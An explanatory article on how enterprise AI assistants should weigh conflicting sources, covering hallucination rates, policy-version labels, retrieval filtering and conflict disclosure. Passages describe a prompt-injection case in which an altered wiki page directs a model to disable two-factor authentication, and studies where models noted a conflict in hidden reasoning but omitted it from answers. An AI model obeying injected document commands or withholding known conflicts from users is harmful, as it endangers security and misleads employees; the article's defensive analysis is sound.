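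A model's willingness to answer is much better evidence that it knows the answer for some current models than for others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts and reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In the autumn 2026 results, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or 69% of those it did not get right.

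The lower this rate, the more an answer counts as evidence. On these questions, getting a full answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 25 for Gemini 4 Argon (1 ÷ 0.04) but only 1.4 for Claude Fable 5.1. A company using Claude Fable 5.1 would need another signal, such as agreement between repeated answers.

It would also have to measure that signal again after each upgrade. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. Models guess partly because of how developers evaluate them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests which count only right answers reward guessing.

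Training can also make a model more reluctant to answer when an error would do more harm. Earlier methods rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones at a fixed rate, so the model learned a single level of caution for all questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. An assistant could then use a threshold of 0.5 for a question about the cafeteria and 0.9 for one about a legal deadline.

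### When more than the prior differs

The adjustment for π is exact only if deployments differ in nothing but how often the documents are right. The right documents must follow the same distribution in every deployment, and so must the wrong ones. The mixtures built from GRACE meet this condition because they combine the same contexts in different proportions.

ClashEval's documents are passages of prose instead of lists of facts, and its errors include numbers and dates altered by varying amounts. On Llama, the selector gave answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. Setting π to the true share of right documents reduced the selector's average calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31, while the error on GRACE was about 0.05. The method still beat most of the others, but GenRead scored higher (−9.5 against −29.1) because it ignored the documents and often abstained.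 On Qwen, the method tied with Astute RAG.

A change in the type of question can do similar damage. An earlier version of the selector had learned from GRACE that the last item in a note was often the answer. On a set of comparison and counting questions, it chose the last item 493 times and was right 14.6% of the time. For example, it answered "Mississippi River" when the question asked for an author who had piloted steamboats.

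These failures matter most when errors have serious consequences, because a threshold of 0.9 is useful only if answers rated above 0.9 are nearly always right. Pham Van and Tran measured how many ClashEval questions their system, running on Qwen, could answer with no more than 5% of its answers wrong. It could answer 93% when every document was right, but only 16% when a tenth of the documents were wrong. They do not consider the method reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

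The invented case depends on the same assumption. It counted six identical answers as evidence for memory because they are rare when memory is wrong, but a model that learned an old statute well will repeat the old deadline every time. Pham Van and Tran saw this kind of error when all six runs named the same wrong doctoral adviser for Richard Dawkins. Suppose the law has recently changed many deadlines, and the model now gives six identical answers in 40% of cases where its memory is wrong, instead of 10%. With the same record of past conflicts, the probability that memory is right falls from 0.56 to 0.24, and the probability that the memo is right rises from 0.39 to 0.67. If the possible errors are equally harmful, the system should now answer 28 days. A company would therefore have to audit laws that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff separately from those that did not.

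## Which source has authority in an enterprise assistant

Auditing past conflicts between a document and the model's memory makes sense when both are evidence about something else, such as the wording of a statute. But the policy in force sets the travel-expenses deadline. Neither pretrained memory nor a fine-tune on last year's handbook has any authority over it, so a system gains nothing by weighing their answers against the policy.

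It is still uncertain whether the passage in the prompt comes from the policy in force. The probability rule applies to that question too, but a company can remove much of the doubt by keeping good records.

### What settles each kind of question

The table gives an ordering for five kinds of workplace question.

| Kind of question | What settles it | What to use if that is missing | What would overturn the answer |
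|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules, such as the expenses deadline | The policy in force on the date that matters | Nothing; send the employee to the policy's owner | An approved amendment, a signed original that differs from the posted copy, or a law that overrides the policy |
| Live records, such as remaining leave | The system that keeps the record, queried when the employee asks | A recent export, with its date | A correction by whoever keeps the record |
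| Public law | The statute or regulation in force where the employee works, as courts read it | Official guidance, then the company's own summary | An amendment, a court ruling, or a mistake about which country's law applies |
| General knowledge, such as how compound interest works | No single source; documents and memory both count as evidence | The model's memory alone | Better evidence |
| Code for a given software version | What that version does when someone runs the code | Documentation for that version, then memory | A different version on the machine that will run the code |

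Pretrained memory has as much authority as retrieved documents only for general knowledge. It is useless for live records, such as an employee's leave balance, because they were not in the training data. For code, the assistant can write a first draft from memory and then run it against the installed version. That check matters because the Llama 3 models tested by Bae and colleagues mostly kept using a function after being told that Python had removed it.

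A single question can fall under two rows. If an employee asks how many dollars she can claim for a 90-euro dinner, the policy determines the limit but not the exchange rate, unless it specifies a conversion rate for claims.

### Labels that show which policy is in force

To apply the first row, the assistant's software has to know which policy is in force. Each document therefore needs a few labels, which its owner fills in and keeps up to date. For the invented expenses example, they might look like this:

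| Label | Current travel policy | Travel chapter of last year's handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance department | Human resources |
| Version | 2026-1 | 2025-1 |
| In effect | From January 1, 2026 | January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Date that decides | Last day of the trip | Last day of the trip |
| Applies to | All employees | All employees |
| Status | In force | Superseded by travel policy 2026-1 |

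The date a policy takes effect is more useful for deciding which document has authority than the date someone last edited the file. A policy that the board approves in November to take effect in January is the newest document in the folder, but it isn't in force until January. Correcting a typo in the old handbook would make the handbook look newer than the policy that replaced it.

The labels also need to describe individual chapters, because a new travel policy replaces only part of a handbook. Since the search retrieves passages, the software should print the labels above each passage it gives the model. Otherwise, a paragraph from page 40 reaches the model without the date from the title page.

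The "applies to" label matters because a policy can be current and still be the wrong one for the person asking. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on invented company policies and introduced faults into the system around them. In one test, the models received text from a different session. In 77.6% of runs, the answer cited a document the system had supplied but was still wrong, as when a model answered 30 days instead of 45. Nothing in such an answer would alert the employee, and a check that only compares answers with their cited documents would pass it.

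The model may ignore labels in the prompt, and Astute RAG did almost as well without its source labels. The company's software should therefore also use the labels before the model sees any documents.

### Finding the right version

Official policies are usually a small part of what a company's search covers. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues generated about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company, in proportions meant to be realistic. They include 275,000 Slack discussions, 120,000 emails and only 5,000 company wiki pages. (China Mobile's EnterpriseRAG is a different benchmark.) To create conflicts, the researchers had a language model write near-copies of some documents with certain facts changed, sometimes in a different application from the original.

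Twenty of the benchmark's 500 questions concern such conflicts. GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly when a keyword search supplied the documents, 16 when an agent browsed the files with shell commands, and 12 when the search compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The keyword search found 82.5% of the documents needed for these questions, the agent 72.5% and the embedding search 55%. The difference in scores therefore probably came more from the search than from how GPT-5.4 handled the contradictions.

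Twenty questions are too few to rank the three methods with confidence, and GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. Most of the researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company. They leave questions that ask for the latest document to future work, so a score of 18 out of 20 doesn't show that an assistant would prefer the current policy.

Even when the search finds the right document, similar ones beside it can cause errors. The AI vendor Seekr tested this on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look much alike from year to year. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports the results:

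| Documents supplied | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only the questions that the models answered. Most of the fall in that row came from searches that selected the wrong record. The smaller fall in the second row occurred even though the prompt contained the correct statement, and Seekr's tracing of which source shaped each answer suggests that the models sometimes drew on a neighboring year.

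This is a vendor's own study, and the second row represents only eight lost answers for Llama and four for Qwen. Both models are also well behind today's best. But last year's handbook and this year's policy are near-copies of the same kind, so the result is a good reason to keep the old version out of the prompt.

### Filtering before the search

Shams measured how much validity labels help, using 80 policies, each with a current and a superseded document, and 240 questions (three wordings per policy). The basic search ranks documents by the words they share with the question. It can also adjust the ranking by each document's status and year, which Shams calls validity, and by a guess at the question's subject area, such as returns or legal. The table shows how often, in percent, the required document ranked first.

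| Search method | Normal conditions | Conflicting evidence | Corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words only | 52.9 | 39.2 | 52.9 |
| Words and validity | 97.5 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Words, validity and guessed subject area | 89.6 | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| Strict filter by the known subject area | 95.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 |

Matching words alone did little better than chance, presumably because the two versions of a policy use nearly the same words. Validity labels almost solved the problem under normal conditions. Guessing the subject area worsened the results because the guess was right for only 88 of the 240 questions, wrong for 14 and undecided for the rest.

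The last row shows the danger of strict filters. When the labels were corrupted, filtering by subject area removed the required document every time, while methods that only adjusted the ranking still put it first about half the time. Shams did not test a strict filter on dates or status, but such a filter would also hide the right policy if someone had entered the wrong date.

Corrupted labels affected the nine language models much less than they affected the ranking. The models succeeded in 90.0% of runs, compared with 90.6% under normal conditions. A run counted as a success only if the search had returned the required document, so that document was usually in the results and the models picked it out. The prompts made this easier by listing each document's answer in a separate field, but Shams has since removed that field from the code.

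For company rules, a filter before the search is still the better choice, because ranking can't recover a policy that never made it into the results. If a search returns five passages and the folder holds five copies of the old handbook, the current policy may not appear at all. The filter can be simple. It keeps a passage if:

start date ≤ date that decides ≤ end date, the policy applies to this employee, and its owner has approved it

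To guard against bad labels, the software can reject any uploaded policy that lacks an owner or a start date. It can also alert the owner when two versions of a policy are in force on the same day, or when none is. If the filter returns nothing, the software can search again without the filter, but only to find out what is missing. The second search might find a policy with a mistyped year, which its owner can then correct.

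Slack messages, slide decks and FAQs that repeat a rule can help the software find the policy but can't replace it, because nobody adopted them as policy. For example, a message that reads "it's 45 days now, see the new travel policy" is useful because it names the policy to look up.

### An expiry date for each fine-tune

A fine-tuned model has no labels that a filter could check, so the company needs a separate register of its fine-tuned models. For each model, the register should list the base model, the training date, the version of every document in the training data, and the rules those documents contained.

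Each rule in the register expires when its source does. The handbook fine-tune in the example expired for travel expenses on December 31, 2025, though it may still be current on parental leave. The whole model is free of outdated rules only until:

expiry = earliest end date among the documents it was trained on

Few companies would retrain a model every time one chapter changes. The register instead lets the software treat expired subjects differently. For a question about travel expenses, it can require a retrieved policy and block any answer the model gives without one. The company should also ask the model about the deadline in several wordings, with and without the policy in the prompt, to see how often it still answers 60. It should repeat the test after retraining.

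It is simpler to leave deadlines, limits and prices out of fine-tuning and keep them in documents that somebody can replace quickly. Fine-tuning can teach a model the company's vocabulary, product names and style, which change slowly. A company that does fine-tune on its policies should at least include their dates in the training text.

### The expenses question in three situations

Suppose first that the employee's trip ended in June 2026 and the search works. The filter removes the handbook, the model receives the current policy, and the answer is 45 days. The model's own figures of 60 and 30 days don't count against that answer.

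Now suppose her trip ended on December 20, 2025, and she asks on February 10, 2026. Under the labels above, the last day of the trip decides which policy applies, so the superseded handbook is the authority and she has until February 18. An assistant that always used the newest policy would tell her the deadline was February 3. If she doesn't mention when she traveled, the assistant needs to ask. If the finance department had instead written the new policy to cover every claim filed after January 1, the 45-day limit would apply, and the "date that decides" label would have to reflect that.

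The hardest case is a trip in June 2026 for which the search returns only the old handbook. Perhaps nobody has added the new policy to the index (the searchable copy of the files), or the employee's account lacks permission to read it. The handbook gives 60 days, and the fine-tuned model gives the same answer without the handbook. This agreement does not confirm the number, because the model learned it from the same handbook. Using pretrained memory instead would be no better, because it would replace an outdated company rule with other companies' rules.

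The software should instead follow the handbook's "superseded by" label and fetch travel policy 2026-1 directly. If that fails, the assistant should refer the employee to the finance department rather than give a deadline. The labels in the index may be as old as the index, so an outdated copy of the handbook could still be labelled "in force". The software should check the status against a central list of policies when the employee asks the question.

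Shams tested a stale index on the same nine models, and no model succeeded in any run. However, his main score counts a refusal to answer as a failure. In his example, the system gave no usable answer when it should have given 45 days, but giving no answer is right if the current policy is missing. Only 0.7% of runs produced a wrong answer that cited a retrieved document. In his abstract, Shams describes such answers as a substantial problem with stale evidence, but in his results they were common only when the text came from the wrong session.

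In a smaller test with LangChain, a software kit for building assistants, Shams added a control step that could allow an answer, reject the evidence, search again a limited number of times or abstain. The system answered correctly or properly declined in 36 of 72 cases without this step and in all 72 with it, although the number of correct answers hardly changed (25 without, 24 with). The test used one model and eight questions, and Shams designed both the faults and the controls. Still, the results suggest that software can handle a missing policy more reliably than the model alone.

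Models may also be better at recognizing that an answer is missing when they haven't learned one in training. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested recognized this on all 20 questions designed to test it, but the company was invented and GPT-5.4 had never trained on its handbook. A model fine-tuned on the answer "60 days" could still give that answer when the retrieved documents don't contain one.

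### Scoring sources that nobody has ranked

Many company files have no owner or status, including meeting notes, suppliers' manuals and market research. For these, a system has to estimate which source is more credible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, have a language model score each conflicting document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The weight of each criterion depends on how much the scores differ. For m documents, where p is a document's share of the total score on one criterion:

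E = −(sum over documents of p × ln p) ÷ ln m

weight = (1 − E) ÷ (sum of 1 − E over all criteria)

If every document scores the same on a criterion, E is 1 and the criterion gets no weight, since it can't help the system choose. The method then ranks documents by how close they are to an ideal document with the best score on every criterion, and how far they are from a document with the worst score on every criterion.

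In an example with two documents and two criteria, the travel policy scores 0.9 on authority and 0.6 on recency, while a newer Slack message scores 0.3 and 0.9. Their shares of the total authority score are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy E is 0.81. Their shares for recency are 0.4 and 0.6, so E is 0.97. Authority therefore gets 87% of the weight, and the policy wins easily. If the policy were compared with last year's handbook, which has equal authority, recency would get all the weight and the policy would win again.

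On 200 factual conflicts that people had also judged, this method chose the right source 82.7% of the time. Letting the language model choose directly gave 78.3%, equal weights 71.2% and random choice 53.4%. Authority and recency had the most weight. Leaving out consistency, which scores a rule higher when it appears in many copies, lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points.

The gain over the model's own choice is about nine cases in 200, and the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on public question sets. The method still picks the wrong source in about one case in six, which isn't good enough for a rule that the company could label itself. It also treats recency as a matter of degree and favors the latest document when documents describe different periods, so it could choose a draft policy for next year over the policy in force.

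### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A company's ranking of sources has to work with the rules that the model's maker has already trained into the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that the context can override. Tool results and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

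This ranking concerns commands, but most of what an assistant retrieves is information. Under the ranking, a command in a retrieved document, such as "forward all claims to this address," has no authority of its own over the model. The ranking doesn't determine whether the model should believe a retrieved statement such as "Claims are due within 45 days." The company can settle that as the assistant's developer, by instructing the model to treat the policy marked "in force" as the authority on expenses. The developer's instructions also outrank the user's, so an employee who insists on 90 days shouldn't be able to change which document counts.

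Delegated authority has limits too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security updates on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to mix ordinary security advice with directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should point out that these directions contradict normal practice and ask the user to confirm them before changing anything.

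OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares it with the earlier text and calls the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The new edition adds a subsection on using context carefully. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as covering what conversations, memories and other evidence reveal about people's intentions and preferences. That helps a model work out what an employee is asking for, but not whether last year's handbook still applies. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so a company needs to test whether the model respects its ordering.

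Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a few absolute limits but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. It compares this with trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgment without a rigid checklist. Anthropic also wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its guidance, so a company building on Claude would do well to explain its ranking of sources in the system prompt. "The travel policy in force decides the deadline, because the finance department will reject claims that miss it" gives the model more information than a bare ranking of folders.

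### Errors in official documents

One objection to a strict ordering of sources is that it repeats official mistakes. If the board signed a policy that says 45 days, but someone typed 54 into the intranet copy, the assistant will give the wrong number to every employee who asks.

The ordering can catch some of these mistakes. A signed original outranks the posted copy, so comparing the two whenever someone uploads a policy would reveal the typo. The statute also outranks the company's summary of it, so in the earlier example, the statute's 21 days to contest a dismissal would override the memo's 28. But this works only if the assistant can look up the statute, and if it has only the memo, it will repeat the error.

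The model's memory can help catch errors in company documents that summarize public facts. If the model's closed-book answer differs from the document, the software can fetch the primary source or ask the legal department before the assistant answers. This check would constantly flag company rules, because many of them differ from common practice on purpose. For these rules, it makes more sense to look for contradictions between official copies and for values outside a range that the owner has set, such as a claims deadline of 450 days.

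Letting the model overrule the document is harder to justify. Phan and Nguyen found very few errors in Vietnam's official table of new administrative units, but most of the models that knew about the reform rarely gave only the new province when asked a plainly worded question. Company files are probably less accurate than a national statistics office's table, but a model's memory of one company's rules is also likely to be worse than its memory of a country's provinces.

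Mistakes in official documents are also easier to fix. Everyone who asks about the deadline gets the same answer, 54 days, so anyone who notices the error can report it, and the document's owner can correct it for everyone with one edit. A model that overrides documents when they appear wrong may give 45 days to one employee and 30 to another who words her question differently, and the finance department can't fix that by editing a file.

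A mistake in an official source does more harm when the assistant acts on it. An employee who reads a wrong deadline can still question it, but she can't if software automatically rejects her claim on day 50. If the two official copies of the policy differ, a person should decide the claim.

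## When and how to tell the user that sources disagree

If two copies of a policy give different numbers and the assistant reports only one, the answer looks settled, and the employee who asked doesn't know there is a conflict to sort out. Conflict disclosure means telling her that the sources disagree and what each one states. In most tests, models disclose fewer than half of the conflicts in the text they are given, and instructing them to disclose conflicts helps only partly. But assistants shouldn't disclose every disagreement, because employees would stop reading the disclosures.

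### Conflicts with facts the models know

Most conflict tests record only which source a model followed. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) also recorded what the model told the user about the conflict. They sampled 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a set of advanced multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to find the wrong option for each question that could best pass for a serious claim, and 142 questions had one. They then kept the 86 questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so a model that followed a false document gave up an answer it could reliably produce.

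One question describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain fluid from the sac around the heart, but the wrong option was to drain the space around the lungs. Another model, with no information about whether that option was right, wrote a confident explanation of it. A formatting step turned the explanation into a short LinkedIn-style post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper.

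Each document came with a low-stakes or a high-stakes request. For the stab wound, the low-stakes user wanted help expanding personal study notes, and the high-stakes user wanted to update an emergency department's treatment protocol. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the responses for six behaviors, which Luo and colleagues together call epistemic transparency.

| Behavior | What the model has to do | Which responses it applies to |
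|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Produce the requested text | All |
| Conflict detection | Point out that the document's central claim contradicts what it knows | All |
| Proposing an alternative | Offer something specific to do instead | Refusals |
| Correction | State that the central claim should change, and give a better account | Texts it produced |
| Attribution | Make clear which statements come from the document and which from the model | Texts it produced |
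| Reader agency | Give the reader enough information to check or dispute the central claim | Texts it produced |

A citation alone doesn't count as attribution, and general hedging doesn't count as reader agency.

### Silent adoption and flagged adoption

In a first, simpler test, five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) read the article version, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. The researchers also used questions from two older test sets, ConflictQA and FaithEval. Together, the models followed the false document in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false.

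Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. The psychology documents misled the models most and also led to the fewest mentions of a conflict.

Silent adoption, the most common failure, occurs when the model follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training and doesn't mention the contradiction. In flagged adoption, which Luo and colleagues saw mostly in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. For example, the invented memo described earlier gives employees 28 days to contest a dismissal when the statute allows 21. "You have 28 days" would be silent adoption. "The usual legal limit is 21 days, but according to the memo you have 28" would be flagged adoption, which is still wrong but gives the employee a reason to check.

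In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Mentioning it may not have caused the better choice, because an implausible document is both easier to reject and easier to comment on. Plausibility could therefore explain much of the link.

The paper describes silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict at all, which goes further than its evidence. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so in some cases the model had written down the disagreement and then left it out of the part the user reads. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned conflicts more often in its justifications than in its reasoning. A company with access to its model's reasoning could search that text for conflicts the model didn't mention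 to the employee.

### Correcting the text or refusing to write it

In the second test, which used the realistic requests, GPT-5.4 usually wrote the text and corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes requests, and when it wrote the text, it was less likely to point out the conflict.

A corrected protocol is immediately useful, but a hurried doctor may paste it in without noticing that it no longer matches her source. A refusal avoids that risk but wastes her time if her document was right. Correcting and refusing also differ less than they seem to, because only nine of the 74 refusals the researchers read contained no output at all. In the others, the model typically offered to write a corrected version, listed several options or drafted the revision.

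The stakes had less effect than they should have. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high, and overall, responses mentioned the conflict about equally often whether the stakes were high or low. Plausibility had a much larger effect. The five models rated each document from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true). The share of responses that mentioned the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. The warnings were therefore mainly about errors that a careful reader might have caught anyway.

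Luo and colleagues expect a good model to be more cautious with documents that look more official, because people are more likely to act on them. This makes sense when every document is false. In a company, an official-looking document is also more likely to be right, so this standard would produce many unnecessary warnings. The tests had no system prompt, so they don't show how much a company could improve disclosure by asking for it there.

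### Asking for disclosure

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from enterprise logs in China. Each question came with about eight instructions on matters such as format, tone and citations. In 309 of the 983 test cases, the supplied documents contradicted each other. Only 27 of these conflicts occurred naturally. The researchers created the other 282 by having a language model write passages with altered facts. The two kinds were about equally difficult for the models.

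"Conflict recognition" is a misleading name for a measure of disclosure, since an answer counts only if it explicitly describes the contradiction. Scores ranged from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did better than the standard DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 29.8%. All of these models are well behind today's best. Some of the omissions may have been reasonable, because the instructions for writing the altered passages didn't require the changed fact to affect the answer.

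Some prompts included explicit rules for handling evidence, such as citing both reports when an audit report and a management report conflict. All 13 models recognized conflicts significantly more often with such rules. However, Miao and colleagues compared 113 cases that happened to include these rules with 193 that didn't, rather than assigning the rules at random. Legal questions, for example, had more of these rules than web searches, and their conflicts may also have been easier to spot. The comparison is a good reason to put a disclosure rule in the system prompt, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

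Small models often fail to report that their sources disagree, even when the prompt tells them to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights pairs of documents that contradicted each other. When told to report any disagreement, the model did so in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, compared with about 11% of answers without that instruction.

### Separate signals for choosing and disclosing

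Assefa and Cho also looked for the cause inside the network. They used the averaging method from earlier steering work and found two directions in the residual stream. One separated answers that followed the first document from answers that followed the second, and the other separated answers that disclosed the conflict from answers that didn't.

The direction for choosing a document was clearest in layer 13, while the model was writing its answer. On new questions, it separated the two choices with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction for disclosure was clearest in layer 17, just before the response began, and scored only 0.77. Gemma 3 1B had a similar separation.

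Steering Qwen along the first direction changed which document it followed. Steering along the second made it disclose the conflict on up to 29 of 109 questions where it had ignored the instruction to do so. Adding a third direction, which discouraged the model from settling on one side, raised this to 46, but 56 answers remained one-sided. In one example, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered only 1989. With steering, it gave both dates and said that it couldn't resolve the conflict from the documents.

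Software could use the two signals to monitor an open-weight model. If the first shows that the model has clearly chosen between conflicting documents but its answer doesn't mention the conflict, the software can hold the answer for review. This method is untested in large models, and the researchers did not reproduce the disclosure steering in Gemma.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee a sensible recommendation either. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) fed misleading documents into conversations about health, finance and safety, asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and then asked what to do. Four models with up to 8 billion weights were no less likely to recommend something dangerous in the next turn after acknowledging a contradiction. This seems to conflict with the link between disclosure and right answers in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, but the two papers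 measure very different things. The four models are also old, acknowledgments were counted by keywords such as "however", and the automated judge greatly overestimated danger, although a human check supported the main result. Because the recommendation came one turn after the acknowledgment, an assistant that warns an employee about conflicting deadlines should repeat the warning if she then asks it to schedule the claim.

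### Long answers

A short answer has one fact to check, but a report may contain dozens. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to check them all. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

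CS-C = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Suppose the assistant summarizes the travel rules from the current policy, last year's handbook and a recent Slack message. The summary claims that the deadline is 45 days and that employees need receipts. The policy and the message support the first claim and the handbook contradicts it, for a ratio of 1/3. All three support the second, for a ratio of 0. CS-C is therefore 0.5, and CS-R is about 0.17. If the summary said that the deadline is 45 days for trips this year and was 60 days last year, each document would support part of the claim. Partial support counts as support, so both scores would fall to 0.

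The method distinguished conflicts from non-conflicts with 93% accuracy on 2,293 examples when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the labeler. Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from web pages that disagreed. About half of all claims conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558.

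These results probably understate what the instructions achieved. A company would want a report to disclose that source A gives 45 days and source B gives 60, but the method may split that sentence into two claims and count both as conflicts.

The scores can also be used as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the researchers told models about the conflicts in their first answers and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to be careful with the evidence. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.4 points over their first answers. In one failure, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several retrieved pages claimed that chewing it was also illegal.

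The method treats every document as equally credible, so a company should run it only on documents that have passed the filter for current policies. Otherwise, last year's handbook would create a conflict in almost every answer about travel.

### The case against disclaimers

Some developers, with good reason, forbid their models to mention a conflict. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, built a system for long documents that define their own rules. They prompt the model to trust the document over its prior knowledge and not to add disclaimers beginning with phrases like "in reality". Their benchmark includes deliberately altered facts. In one task, the model assists a physics laboratory in a parallel dimension, where a remark about the usual laws of physics would be useless. The complete system raised the share of tasks that Kimi K2.5 passed from 15.4% to 21.4%, but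 the researchers did not test the ban on disclaimers separately.

The same argument applies to a company's own rules, where "Note that most companies allow 30 days" adds nothing. But for the memo about dismissals, a ban on disclaimers would hide the error. The system prompt should therefore forbid disclaimers about rules the company sets and allow them about public facts.

A second objection is that people ignore warnings they see too often. Hospitals have long had this problem, because their software warns staff about drug interactions, allergies and much else. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes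 a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study's design can't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

Irrelevant alerts are a particular problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions that an override isn't proof of fatigue, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have had a good reason to dismiss it.

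A sentence in a chat answer interrupts less than a hospital alert does, so the hospital numbers won't carry over directly. But *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users also stop noticing repeated AI disclaimers, and may even take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Both objections apply mostly to general or irrelevant warnings, while specific signs of trouble can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who saw a model's explanation trusted the AI more and were worse at catching its errors than those who had only the source PDF. When sources conflict, the assistant should therefore show the employee what they state, with links, rather than argue that it chose well.

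### A rule for flagging

Suppose the assistant has chosen an answer, and its software has to decide whether to add a note about a source that disagrees. The note helps only if the other source is right, the employee changes her plans because of the note, and acting on the wrong answer would have cost her something. Its expected value is therefore:

value of the note = a × p × L

Here a is the chance that the note changes what she does, p is the chance that the other source is right, and L is her loss if she acts on the wrong answer. The note also has a cost, c, which covers the time to read it and a small loss of attention to later notes. The software should add the note if:

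a × p × L > c

The value of p depends on how close the sources are in credibility. It is near 0 when one source clearly has authority and reaches 0.5 when two sources are equally credible and one of them must be right. The value of a is 0 if both answers lead to the same action, as when the employee is about to file her claim anyway. It is also 0 if the sources differ only superficially. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a prompt that labels superficial differences "No Conflict" and separates them from outdated information and genuine differences of opinion.

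For the expenses example, assume the claim is worth $400, a note costs the equivalent of $0.50, and half of employees would act on the note. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What disagrees with the policy in force | p | Value of the note | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handbook marked as superseded | 0.0005 | $0.10 | Answer without a note |
| A later email from the finance department | 0.1 | $20 | Answer with a short note |
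| A second version, also marked as in force | 0.5 | $100 | Hand the question to the policy's owner |

The formula determines only whether to mention the conflict. The assistant should leave the question to the user when neither answer's probability reaches the threshold for committing to it.

The model's memory of other companies' rules has a p of 0 here, so it never justifies a note. For the dismissal memo, p is well above 0, and an employee who relies on the memo may lose her claim, so a note is clearly worthwhile.

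When the possible loss is smaller, p must be higher to justify adding the note. If the claim were for a $10 parking receipt, the note would be worth adding only if p were above 10%.

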